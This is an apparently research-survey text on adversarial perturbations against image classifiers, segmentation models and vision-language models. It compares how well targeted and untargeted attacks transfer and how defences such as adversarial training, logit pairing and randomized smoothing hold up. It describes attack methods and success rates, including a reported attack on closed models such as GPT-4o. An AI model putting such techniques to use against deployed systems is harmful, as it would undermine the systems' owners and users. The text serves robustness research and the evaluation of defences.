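A model's output format can make some masks impossible to produce at any perturbation budget. Suppose a model computes its logits on a 256 by 256 grid and then enlarges them to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by linear interpolation, as SAM is usually described as doing. Between two neighbouring grid points, the logit can cross zero at most once, so a row of pixels can switch between object and background at most 255 times. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide needs 1,023 switches per row, so no image, perturbed or not, can produce it.

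Most conceivable masks are impossible because the model computes each mask from a smaller grid of logits. Each of the mask's 1,048,576 pixels gets a fixed weighted average of the 65,536 grid logits and belongs to the mask if that average is above zero. The grids that make a pixel's average exactly zero form a flat boundary through the origin in the 65,536-dimensional space of possible grids. Together, the pixels' boundaries divide that space into at most about 2^354,000 regions, each with its own mask, while there are 2^1,048,576 conceivable masks.

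Nearly all the excluded masks look like random noise, which few attackers would want. A large, simple shape loses very little accuracy. If a 400-by-400-pixel square came out two pixels too small on every side, its IoU with the target would still be 0.98, whereas the same error on an 8-by-8-pixel square would reduce it to 0.25. The actual errors could be smaller, because the attacker can move an edge between two grid points by adjusting how far the logits at those points are from zero.

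## Does the choice survive when the attacker cannot see the model?

An attacker who cannot see a model needs a perturbation that transfers, meaning one made on a surrogate model that also works on the real model, called the victim. For years, transferred perturbations could easily make an image classifier give a wrong label, but rarely the one the attacker chose. The best recent methods have greatly narrowed that gap, but it is still wide with most methods.

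Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared the two goals on five ImageNet networks. They took 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly and picked an unrelated target label for each. They then computed perturbations on one network at a time and tested them on the other four.

Untargeted perturbations computed on one network made other networks mislabel 61% to 95% of the photographs. Targeted perturbations always produced the chosen label on the network used to compute them, but did so on the other networks in only 0% to 4% of cases. The perturbations were also large, changing a typical pixel value by about 23 brightness steps, while a budget of 16/255 allows a change of at most 16.

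Chosen labels transferred much better when Liu and colleagues used four networks as surrogates and averaged their predicted probabilities. The table shows the results on the fifth network, which they had left out.

| Victim | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 11% |

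The three ResNets are similar, so an attacker who leaves out one of them still has two similar models among the surrogates. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no such counterparts, and the chosen label transferred to them less often. The targeted perturbations were also larger than the untargeted ones, with a typical change of about 30 brightness steps instead of 17.

### Why errors transfer more easily

Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by mapping the labels around a photograph of an anemone fish. They moved away from the photograph in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded each network's label at every point on the resulting plane.

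All five networks gave the correct label only in a small area around the photograph, and these areas had nearly the same boundaries. A perturbation that moves the image out of the area for one network will therefore often do so for the others. The attacker doesn't need a very accurate direction. Even moving the opposite way along the gradient, which should at first make VGG-16 more confident in the correct label, led out of the area sooner than moving in a random direction.

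Reaching a chosen label requires more precision. Each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so most targets did not occur there. Liu and colleagues then mapped a plane that contained the target, using a perturbation computed on four of the networks. The areas with the target label lined up well on those four, but the fifth network's area was much smaller.

They also found that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles, so a step that is very effective on the surrogate may have little effect on the victim. Suppose a perturbation can shift the gap between two logits by 20 on the surrogate but by only 4 on the victim. If the victim's correct label leads its closest rival by 2 and the attacker's target by 10, a shift of 4 is enough to cause an error but leaves the target 6 behind. At that ratio, the attacker needs a shift of 50 on the surrogate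 to make the victim output the target, far more than is needed to make the surrogate output it.

### More steps and a simpler loss

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that a team in a 2017 contest had results similar to those of Liu and colleagues. With a budget of 16/255, the team's untargeted attack succeeded on 91.69% of images against Inception V4, which the team had held out for testing. The team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well. It tried altering the image at random while computing the targeted attack, but dropped the idea because the attack became much less successful even on the surrogates.

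In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that randomly altering the image helps a great deal if the attacker takes enough steps. Before each step, their attack may resize the image and pad it, with new random settings each time. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on details of the surrogate. Earlier researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks kept improving for much longer.

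Zhao and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −z_t, which is just the negative of the target's logit, so minimizing it raises that logit. The table shows how often perturbations computed on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on three other networks, at a budget of 16/255.

| Loss and number of steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
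| Cross-entropy, 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit loss, 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit loss, 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

With 300 steps, the attack took about three seconds per image, so the extra computation is hardly an obstacle.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to its gradient, which, unlike that of cross-entropy, doesn't shrink as the target's probability approaches 1.

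This is probably not the whole explanation, because their attack rescales each gradient to a standard size, so a smaller gradient alone would rarely change the step. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers those of its closest rivals, while the logit loss only raises the target's. The closest rivals may be different on the victim, and then lowering the surrogate's wastes part of the budget. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also lowers the leading rival's logit, and Zhao and colleagues found that it transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

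The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 produced the target on VGG-16 in 62.7% of cases, but those computed on VGG-16 produced it on ResNet-50 in only 11.2%. Inception-v3 was hard to attack and also a poor surrogate, since perturbations computed on it produced the target on any other network in at most 5.3% of cases. ResNet and DenseNet have connections that let signals skip layers, which may make them better surrogates.

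Success also depends on which class the attacker chooses. When Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss, the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time for the class with the second-highest score on the clean image, 71.0% for the class ranked 500th and 52.8% for the class ranked last. Cross-entropy did better on the second-ranked class, at 89.9%, but much worse on the last-ranked one, at 25.1%.

An attacker can also improve a finished perturbation by adjusting it with features from the surrogate's middle layers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* does this and averages the intermediate results. For perturbations computed with cross-entropy on DenseNet-121, this raised the targeted success rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. The gain was smaller for attacks that already transferred well.

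### What the perturbation contains

When Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and removed the limit on the perturbation, the resulting images showed recognizable features of the target class. They conclude that a chosen label transfers when the perturbation contains features that different models have learned and that people can also understand. An untargeted attack doesn't need them, since it only has to disturb the features that support the correct label.

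Another test added a pattern for each of the 1,000 labels to 1,000 photographs, at a budget of 16/255. Each pattern was computed from a plain gray image, without using any photographs. When tested on the network used to compute them, the patterns produced the chosen label 65.9% of the time on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 4.7% on Inception-v3. Because the patterns were not fitted to the photographs, those that worked must have supplied much of the evidence for the target label themselves.

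The features can be invisible to people. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target label for each training image and perturbed the image until a classifier gave it that label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with the target labels, so a picture of a dog might be labeled a cat. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified unperturbed images far better than chance, so it must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations.

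This makes it less surprising that chosen labels can transfer, but it doesn't mean they will transfer reliably. The network in that experiment learned to use the features in the perturbation because they were the best guide to the label. A victim model that is already trained also responds to the dog, so the perturbation has to outweigh that response.

Some attackers train a generator to put the target's features into the perturbation. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduced TTP, which trains the generator so that a surrogate model responds to perturbed images much as it responds to real images of the target class. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' measurements to compare TTP with the logit loss on DenseNet-121.

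| Surrogates and budget | TTP generator | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet, 16/255 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| One ResNet, 8/255 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| Four ResNets, 16/255 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Four ResNets, 8/255 | 63.2% | 92.6% |

The generator was slightly better with one surrogate and the larger budget, and worse in the other three cases. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it relies on clear patterns of the target class, which are harder to fit into a smaller budget. With four surrogates and the logit loss, the attacker got the chosen label 92.6% of the time at 8/255. But all the surrogates were ResNets, and attacks built on ResNets transfer easily to DenseNet-121, so this is close to the best case for the attacker.

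TTP also needs a separate generator for each target class, or 1,000 to cover ImageNet. Multi-target generators reduce the training required by taking the target label as an input, so one generator can serve many classes. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) contrasts generator-based methods with ones that only optimize the image, which have received more attention because they need no additional training.

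### Seven victims in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers in their 2026 benchmark, all at a budget of 16/255. They ran several methods in both untargeted and targeted form. The next table compares the two forms for BSR and L2T, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before each step. L2T learns during the attack which combinations of image transformations to use.

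| Victim | BSR, any wrong label | BSR, chosen label | L2T, any wrong label | L2T, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96.8% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 95.6% | 25.9% | 94.2% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 90.8% | 15.1% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 54.3% | 4.4% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 79.9% | 31.1% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | 89.3% | 55.8% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 84.7% | 29.2% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

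BSR and L2T caused errors about equally often, at 84% to 85% on average over the seven victims, but BSR produced the chosen label on 27% of images and L2T on 78%. How often a method causes errors is therefore a poor guide to how often it produces the chosen label. OPS, the best untargeted method in the benchmark, caused errors on 96% of images on average across these victims and produced the chosen label on 24%. For BFA, which disrupts the features that matter most to the surrogate, the averages were 81% for errors and 4% for the chosen label.

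The bottom four victims in the table are vision transformers, which are built differently from the convolutional surrogate. ViT was the hardest to attack for both goals. The other three were not consistently harder than the convolutional networks, and Visformer was the easiest to force to a chosen label.

On Visformer, L2T's targeted version produced the chosen label more often than its untargeted version caused any error, probably because Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones only 10. With equal steps, targeted attacks would do worse relative to untargeted ones than the table shows.

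L2T was originally an untargeted method, yet it beat every specialized targeted method that Wang and colleagues tested in the same category. The best of those, *Everywhere Attack*, averaged 54% over the same seven victims. It places the target in many small regions of the image so that the target is present in whichever regions a victim model relies on. Clean Feature Mixup, which blends features from other, unperturbed images into the surrogate's calculations, averaged 48%.

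Generators varied just as widely. TTP produced the chosen label for 71.8% of images on VGG-16 but 8.0% on ViT. AIM, which gives its generator an additional image of the target class and injects that image's content, reached 51.6% and 12.2%. M3D, which trains its generator against two surrogates at once and penalizes perturbations on which they disagree, reached 89.2% and 32.5%. Adding features of the target seems to help less than making sure different models respond to those features.

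Using several surrogates isn't always enough to get a chosen label from a very different victim model. Wang and colleagues also tested averaging the surrogates' predictions. The untargeted version, computed on four convolutional networks, made the four transformers misclassify 32% to 68% of images. The targeted version produced the chosen label for less than 1% of images on each transformer.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers set up each attack. In the benchmark, the logit loss produced the chosen label on VGG-16 in 22.8% of cases, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test with the same kind of surrogate. It also failed on the surrogate itself in 43% of cases, although a white-box attack at this budget should nearly always succeed. Wang and colleagues recommend a newer and more robust set of weights for ResNet, which may be part of the reason. The benchmark's best results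 are therefore stronger evidence of what an attacker can achieve than its poor results are of what is impossible.

### Perturbing the inside of a model

An attacker who can change a model's internal features directly may not need to alter the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such changes hardly transfer, even between networks with the same design and training data.

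Suppose one network turns an image into two features, (3, 1), and outputs the first, 3. A second network computes the same features in the opposite order, (1, 3), and outputs the second, so the two networks' outputs match on every image. If an attacker subtracts 4 from the first feature in both networks, the first network's output falls to −1, but the second network's output stays at 3. If the attacker instead changes the image so that the first network's output falls to −1, the second network's output also falls to −1.

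Gupta and colleagues generalize this to networks whose features are rotated versions of each other. If the rotation is random and there are H features, a change that is optimal for one network has on average about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the other, or about 3.5% as much with 512 features. The effect is as likely to help the attacker as to harm them.

They then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in the random seed, and computed perturbations to move 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Image perturbations often produced the chosen class on networks that weren't used to compute them. Feature perturbations rarely did, and the exceptions were in the first layer, where the networks' features may not have diverged much yet. The smallest perturbation limit was 0.25, which would be 64 brightness steps if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the image results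 may not hold for barely visible changes.

This finding doesn't count against attacks that use features to compute a change to the image, for example by matching the features of a target photograph. The victim computes its own features from the altered image, so they don't have to be in the same order as the surrogate's.

### Putting the target into the picture

Attackers can also get a chosen label to transfer by giving up the small perturbation budget. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) generate new pictures of the same subject, such as a particular corgi, in other poses and places, and look for ones that a classifier gives the target label. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a secondary object, called a carrier, to the background. The carrier can be unrelated to the target class, share some of its features,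 or belong to it. They report that the more the carrier resembles the target, the better the chosen label transfers.

They support this with a bound on the share T of classifiers that output the target:

- T ≥ 1 − 2κ/γ²

Here γ is the margin by which an ideal classifier, one that judges only what the picture really contains, would prefer the target to any other class. κ limits how much real classifiers differ from the ideal one on average, measured by KL divergence. The bound follows in three steps:

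1. If a real classifier doesn't rank the target first, its probabilities must differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total.
2. By a standard inequality, its KL divergence from the ideal classifier is then at least γ²/2.
3. If the average divergence is at most κ, no more than a share 2κ/γ² of classifiers can differ that much.

For example, with κ = 0.05, a margin of 0.5 guarantees that at least 60% of classifiers output the target, but a margin of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

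The bound applies only if γ is positive, meaning that an ideal classifier would also output the target. After an ordinary perturbation, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the ideal classifier would output "dog" and the bound cannot be used to predict whether the target transfers. Even with a carrier, the bound applies only if the ideal classifier would rank the secondary object's class above the main subject's. The theory therefore explains the transfer of real evidence for a class better than the transfer of a false label.

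### Looser and stricter targets

Commercial systems often return several descriptive words instead of one label, so whether an attack succeeded is partly a matter of judgment. Liu and colleagues submitted adversarial images to Clarifai, an online image-recognition service whose models and training data they didn't know. When they used four surrogate models to compute the targeted images, 76% received labels unrelated to the original subject and 18% received labels close to the target. For a picture of a rose hip altered to be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%.

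Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels. The list omitted the correct label for 51% of the images and included the target for 18%. An image can count as a targeted success here without counting as an untargeted one, because the list may include both labels.

Vision-language models describe an image in free text, so attacks on them are tested differently. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against closed models such as GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the perturbed image resembled its description of a target image. Many different sentences can meet this requirement, which makes it looser than matching an exact label, so the figure isn't comparable with those for classifiers.

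Targeted attacks may transfer less well when the target output is more specific. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes this to explain why targeted attacks on speech recognition rarely transfer. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English transcripts, so an attacker targeting a transcript has to specify the output far more precisely.

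If the same is true in vision, chosen masks and label maps should transfer less well than chosen labels. The few available results fit this. Zheng and colleagues' attack on SAM lost more than half of its overlap with the target masks on larger versions of the model, and Metzen and colleagues' street-scene pattern disrupted a second network but did not make it return the chosen scene. However, neither attack used the methods that have since made chosen labels transfer much better, so the precision of the target may only partly explain the poor transfer.

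## Do defences take away the attacker's choice?

Adversarial training, the standard defence, is better at stopping an attacker from forcing a chosen label than at preventing errors in general. When perturbations were small, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers mislabelled more than half of the perturbed images but almost never returned the attacker's target label, which was picked at random. Larger perturbations restored much of the attacker's ability to force the target label. For segmentation, researchers have mostly measured how much accuracy a defended model loses under attack, not whether an attacker can force it to output a chosen map.

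### Training on perturbed images

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the current version of the model before each update of its weights, then trains it to give the perturbed images their correct labels. In the notation used for attacks, the aim is to

- minimize, over the weights, the average of max J(x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ within the budget

The maximum inside the formula is an untargeted attack. A model that resisted it perfectly would also resist every targeted attack, because a targeted attack has to cause an error to succeed. In practice the defender approximates the maximum with a few PGD steps, and too few steps can produce a model that makes errors harder to find without removing them. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of one to 16 steps, then attacked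 them at 8/255 by aiming at each wrong class in turn. Accuracy was 0% for networks trained with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with 16. Training with one or two steps made the loss around an image so jagged that its gradient was a poor guide to finding errors.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 30 steps per image on ImageNet, which took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for a ResNet-152. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. With added denoising layers, the network labeled 65.3% of these images correctly after adversarial training, compared with 79.1% after normal training.

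### The same models under both objectives

Xie and colleagues trained and tested their network against attacks aimed at random labels, with a budget of 16/255. Their accuracy figures count any wrong label as an error, even if it wasn't the attacker's target. Accuracy was 55.7% after ten steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000, so more steps would have helped the attacker little.

Qin and colleagues then ran an untargeted attack on the published network, which cut its accuracy on the first 1,000 test images to 7.5%. They also tested six ImageNet networks against both targeted and untargeted attacks. Two of these networks used their own training method, which penalizes curvature in the loss near the training images.

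| Budget and defence | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, with denoising layers | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255, loss kept nearly linear | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255, with denoising layers | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
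| 16/255, loss kept nearly linear | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, the network with denoising layers mislabeled 61.1% of the perturbed images and returned the random target for 0.4%. It had already mislabeled about half of those 61.1% without an attack. The defence reduced the attacker's control, since reaching a random target on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network had required changing no pixel by more than about 1.5 brightness steps on average. At 16/255, the attacker could cause an error on nearly every image and get the chosen label on about two in five.

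The last column probably understates what an attacker could do. The attack raised only the gap between the target's logit and the correct label's, so a third label can still have the highest logit.

When the limit on perturbation size lies between what untargeted and targeted attacks need, their success rates can differ greatly even if the sizes needed differ only modestly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the size needed instead of the success rate. For a ResNet-50 on food photographs of 400 by 400 pixels, adversarial training raised the mean squared error needed for an untargeted attack 33-fold. Reaching an average target then took a typical change only 1.6 times as large as causing any error. Of the other two defences they tried on this network, removing noise from the image first raised the untargeted figure by only about half, and JPEG compression lowered it. They don't report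 targeted attacks on the undefended version, so it is unclear whether adversarial training widened the gap between the two kinds of attack or made both harder together.

### Why random targets flatter a defence

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A photograph of one breed may be close to the labels of several others but far from "teapot", and a random target is much more likely to be a distant label like "teapot". Suppose an attack can change a photograph's label to any of 10 of the 999 wrong labels. An untargeted attack needs to find only one of the 10, but a random target is among them only about 1% of the time. If attacks aimed at the other 989 labels left the correct label in place, the defence would score about 99% in a test with random targets, on an image that it doesn't protect from untargeted attacks.

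Targets close to the correct label have the opposite effect. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared untargeted attacks on defended classifiers with versions aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted versions left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for one attack and 29 of 32 for another. On one of Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 55.3% under an untargeted attack and 49.8% when they tried every wrong label as a target. A targeted test can therefore be very lenient or very strict, depending on how the evaluator picks the targets.

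### The collapse of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that adds a second term to the training loss. With x̃ for the perturbed version of image x and f for the logits, the term is

- λ · (distance between f(x) and f(x̃)), averaged over the training images

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the clean and perturbed versions of an image the same label. Adversarial logit pairing adds a term that also pushes the network to give both versions similar scores for all the other classes. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for their version of ordinary adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

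All the attacks behind these figures aimed at a random label or the least likely one. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because an untargeted one may only swap two similar dog breeds, which they didn't consider a meaningful failure. The attacks ran for at most ten iterations, each changing a pixel value by at most two brightness levels. They could therefore move a value by at most 20 levels, while the budget spans 32, from −16 to +16.

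Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, kept the random targets and the budget but ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps. The network returned the attacker's label for 98.6% of images and the correct one for 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. At this budget, the defended network did no better than one with no defence. The defence only slowed the search, by making the loss bumpier near some images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already warned that a model is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

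The result applies to the models that Kannan and colleagues released. They told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, judged the method slightly more favourably. They found that it may add some robustness, especially in combination with adversarial training, but much less than claimed. Two variants from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation only made it harder for gradient attacks to find perturbations that still existed.

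The short attack is enough to explain this collapse, since Engstrom and colleagues broke the defence without changing the attack's objective. The denoising network, by contrast, withstood 2,000 steps toward random targets but lost almost all its accuracy when the attacker accepted any error.

### What to report

Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of the objectives implies that papers presenting an attack should show targeted success, while those presenting a defence should show accuracy under untargeted attack. They argue that the advice to prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, which Kannan and colleagues had followed, was meant for people evaluating attacks. They also object to training with targeted attacks, because lowering the loss on another class is not the same as finding the highest loss on the correct one.

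A defender may still care only about particular errors. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can test a defence's claim otherwise. The claim for logit pairing included these details, so a single experiment could contradict it.

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for defended classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses the stricter rule for defences, counting any wrong label as a success for the attacker. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best models had reached about 60% by 2023. These models still mislabel about a quarter to two-fifths of images under attack, so an attacker might get a chosen label on some of them, but the scores don't measure how often.

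### Robust segmentation

For several years, adversarial training seemed to protect segmentation models unusually well, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) suspected that the tests had been too weak. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, they ran ten attacks at 8/255 on 22 defended models and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes street scenes. DDC and SegPGD, the attacks used to produce the training images, were designed for segmentation.

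| Training | Correct pixels, clean | Correct pixels, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% |
| DDC, half of the images perturbed | 92.8% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half perturbed | 91.8% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| PGD, all perturbed | 83.8% | 51.5% | 32.7% | 16.4% |
| SegPGD, all perturbed | 83.3% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 20.3% |

The models trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images had no measurable robustness. Training only on perturbed images improved robustness but roughly halved the mIoU on clean photographs.

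Testing with only one attack could have given a very different impression. On another network trained with DDC, mIoU averaged image by image was 49.6% without an attack. One setting of Dense Adversary Generation reduced it to 45.3%, and one of Halmosi and colleagues' attacks reduced it to 0.6%.

The two best models in the study, newer networks trained only on perturbed images from PASCAL VOC, protected large objects better than small ones. Under attack, the larger model's mIoU over the whole dataset fell from 73.5% to 32.7%. When Halmosi and colleagues averaged mIoU over individual images and left out the background, which gives small objects more weight, it fell from 43.5% to 7.5%. In their example pictures, small birds vanish from the mask while most of a large bird stays.

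All ten attacks were designed to make pixels wrong, so they give only indirect evidence on whether an attacker can choose the output map. Making every pixel wrong does not show whether an attacker could choose the wrong labels. Where 69.8% of pixels stay correct, the known attacks change about 30% on average. A target map that differs from the true one at half of the pixels is therefore probably infeasible for most photographs, although an untried attack might do better. A map that only deletes a distant pedestrian could differ at less than 1% of pixels, and the loss of small objects suggests such deletions remain feasible.

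In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train segmentation models on attacks that start with the pixels the model is least confident about and gradually include more confident ones. A DeepLabv3 network trained this way with seven-step attacks had an mIoU of 71.5% on clean PASCAL VOC images and 26.6% after a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Ordinary PGD training gave 65.8% and 25.1%, so most of the improvement was on clean images.

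These robustness figures are probably too high. Song and colleagues tested with at most 20 PGD steps, and doubling the steps from 10 to 20 lowered the mIoU from 39.9% to 26.6%, with no sign of levelling off. Their training loss also combines clean and perturbed images, as did the training of the models whose scores fell to zero in 2024. Song and colleagues didn't run the ten-attack test or try to force a chosen map.

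### When the perturbation starts to show the target

Forcing a label on a robust model often changes what people see in the picture. Qin and colleagues found what appeared to be parts of objects from other classes laid over the original in images perturbed at 16/255. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used this effect to generate pictures. They started from rough, blurry images and took gradient steps that raised an adversarially trained classifier's score for a chosen class. This produced recognizable pictures of that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary classifier gives something closer to noise.

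A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the faint patterns that sway an ordinary network unreliable as evidence. The network then has to depend on larger features, such as shapes and textures, so an attacker who wants the label "cat" has to add some of a cat's features to the image. This would also help perturbations transfer to other models, which respond to the same features. Kannan and colleagues found that perturbations computed on their logit-pairing model reduced another defended network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. They attributed this to the logit-pairing model's multi-step adversarial training.

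Whether such an image is still an adversarial example depends on the definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three that researchers use. Write f for the classifier's label and c for the true one:

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

A faint perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, so the definitions nearly always agree. But if the attacker alters a photograph of a dog until people see a cat, and the model labels it "cat", the image meets the first two definitions but not the third, because that label is now correct. Many images fall in between, with a dog still visible under traces of something else. Qin and colleagues suspect that a perturbation limit of 16/255 is too large for a fair test on ImageNet.

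The problem also occurs at 8/255 on the small CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about 90%, because some images no longer matched their original labels. In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used robust networks to compute fairly small perturbations that pushed people's answers toward a category chosen in advance. Perturbations of the same size computed on ordinary networks had little effect on people. An attacker using perturbations that also sway people can choose the output, but partly by changing what the picture shows.

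### Proofs that cover every target

A certificate is a proof that the model's label for an image stays the same under every perturbation within a budget. On ImageNet, it therefore rules out all 999 other labels without a separate test for each.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, can provide certificates for large networks. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can shift the votes only by a limited amount. If the leading label gets a share p of the votes and label t gets a share q, t cannot overtake it unless the perturbation's Euclidean length is at least

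- R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, the leading label gets 90% of the votes, the runner-up 9% and the label the attacker wants 0.1%. No perturbation shorter than 0.66 can make the runner-up win, and none shorter than 1.09 can make the attacker's label win. The certificate against any error is the smallest such length, 0.66. The same votes therefore give stronger protection against the unlikely label. The defender can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

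Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations up to a Euclidean length of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. A certificate at 0.5 would cover a typical untargeted perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, which had a length of 0.32, but not a typical perturbation aimed at a random target, which had a length of 0.96.

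A certified ℓ2 length of 0.5 covers very little of the usual ℓ∞ budget. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by one brightness step gives a perturbation of length 1.52. Changing all of them by eight steps gives 12.2, about 24 times the certified length. Within the certified length, an attacker could change only about 254 values by eight steps.

Other methods certify the ℓ∞ budget directly, mostly on small images. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang, He and Wang certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. A larger share, 74%, later withstood AutoAttack, but without proof that no other attack could succeed.

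Smoothing also works for segmentation, where the defender can certify pixels individually. The attacker can't force any target map that changes a certified pixel's label. If 90% of an image's pixels are certified, the attacker can choose labels only within the remaining 10%, which could still be enough to erase a small object.
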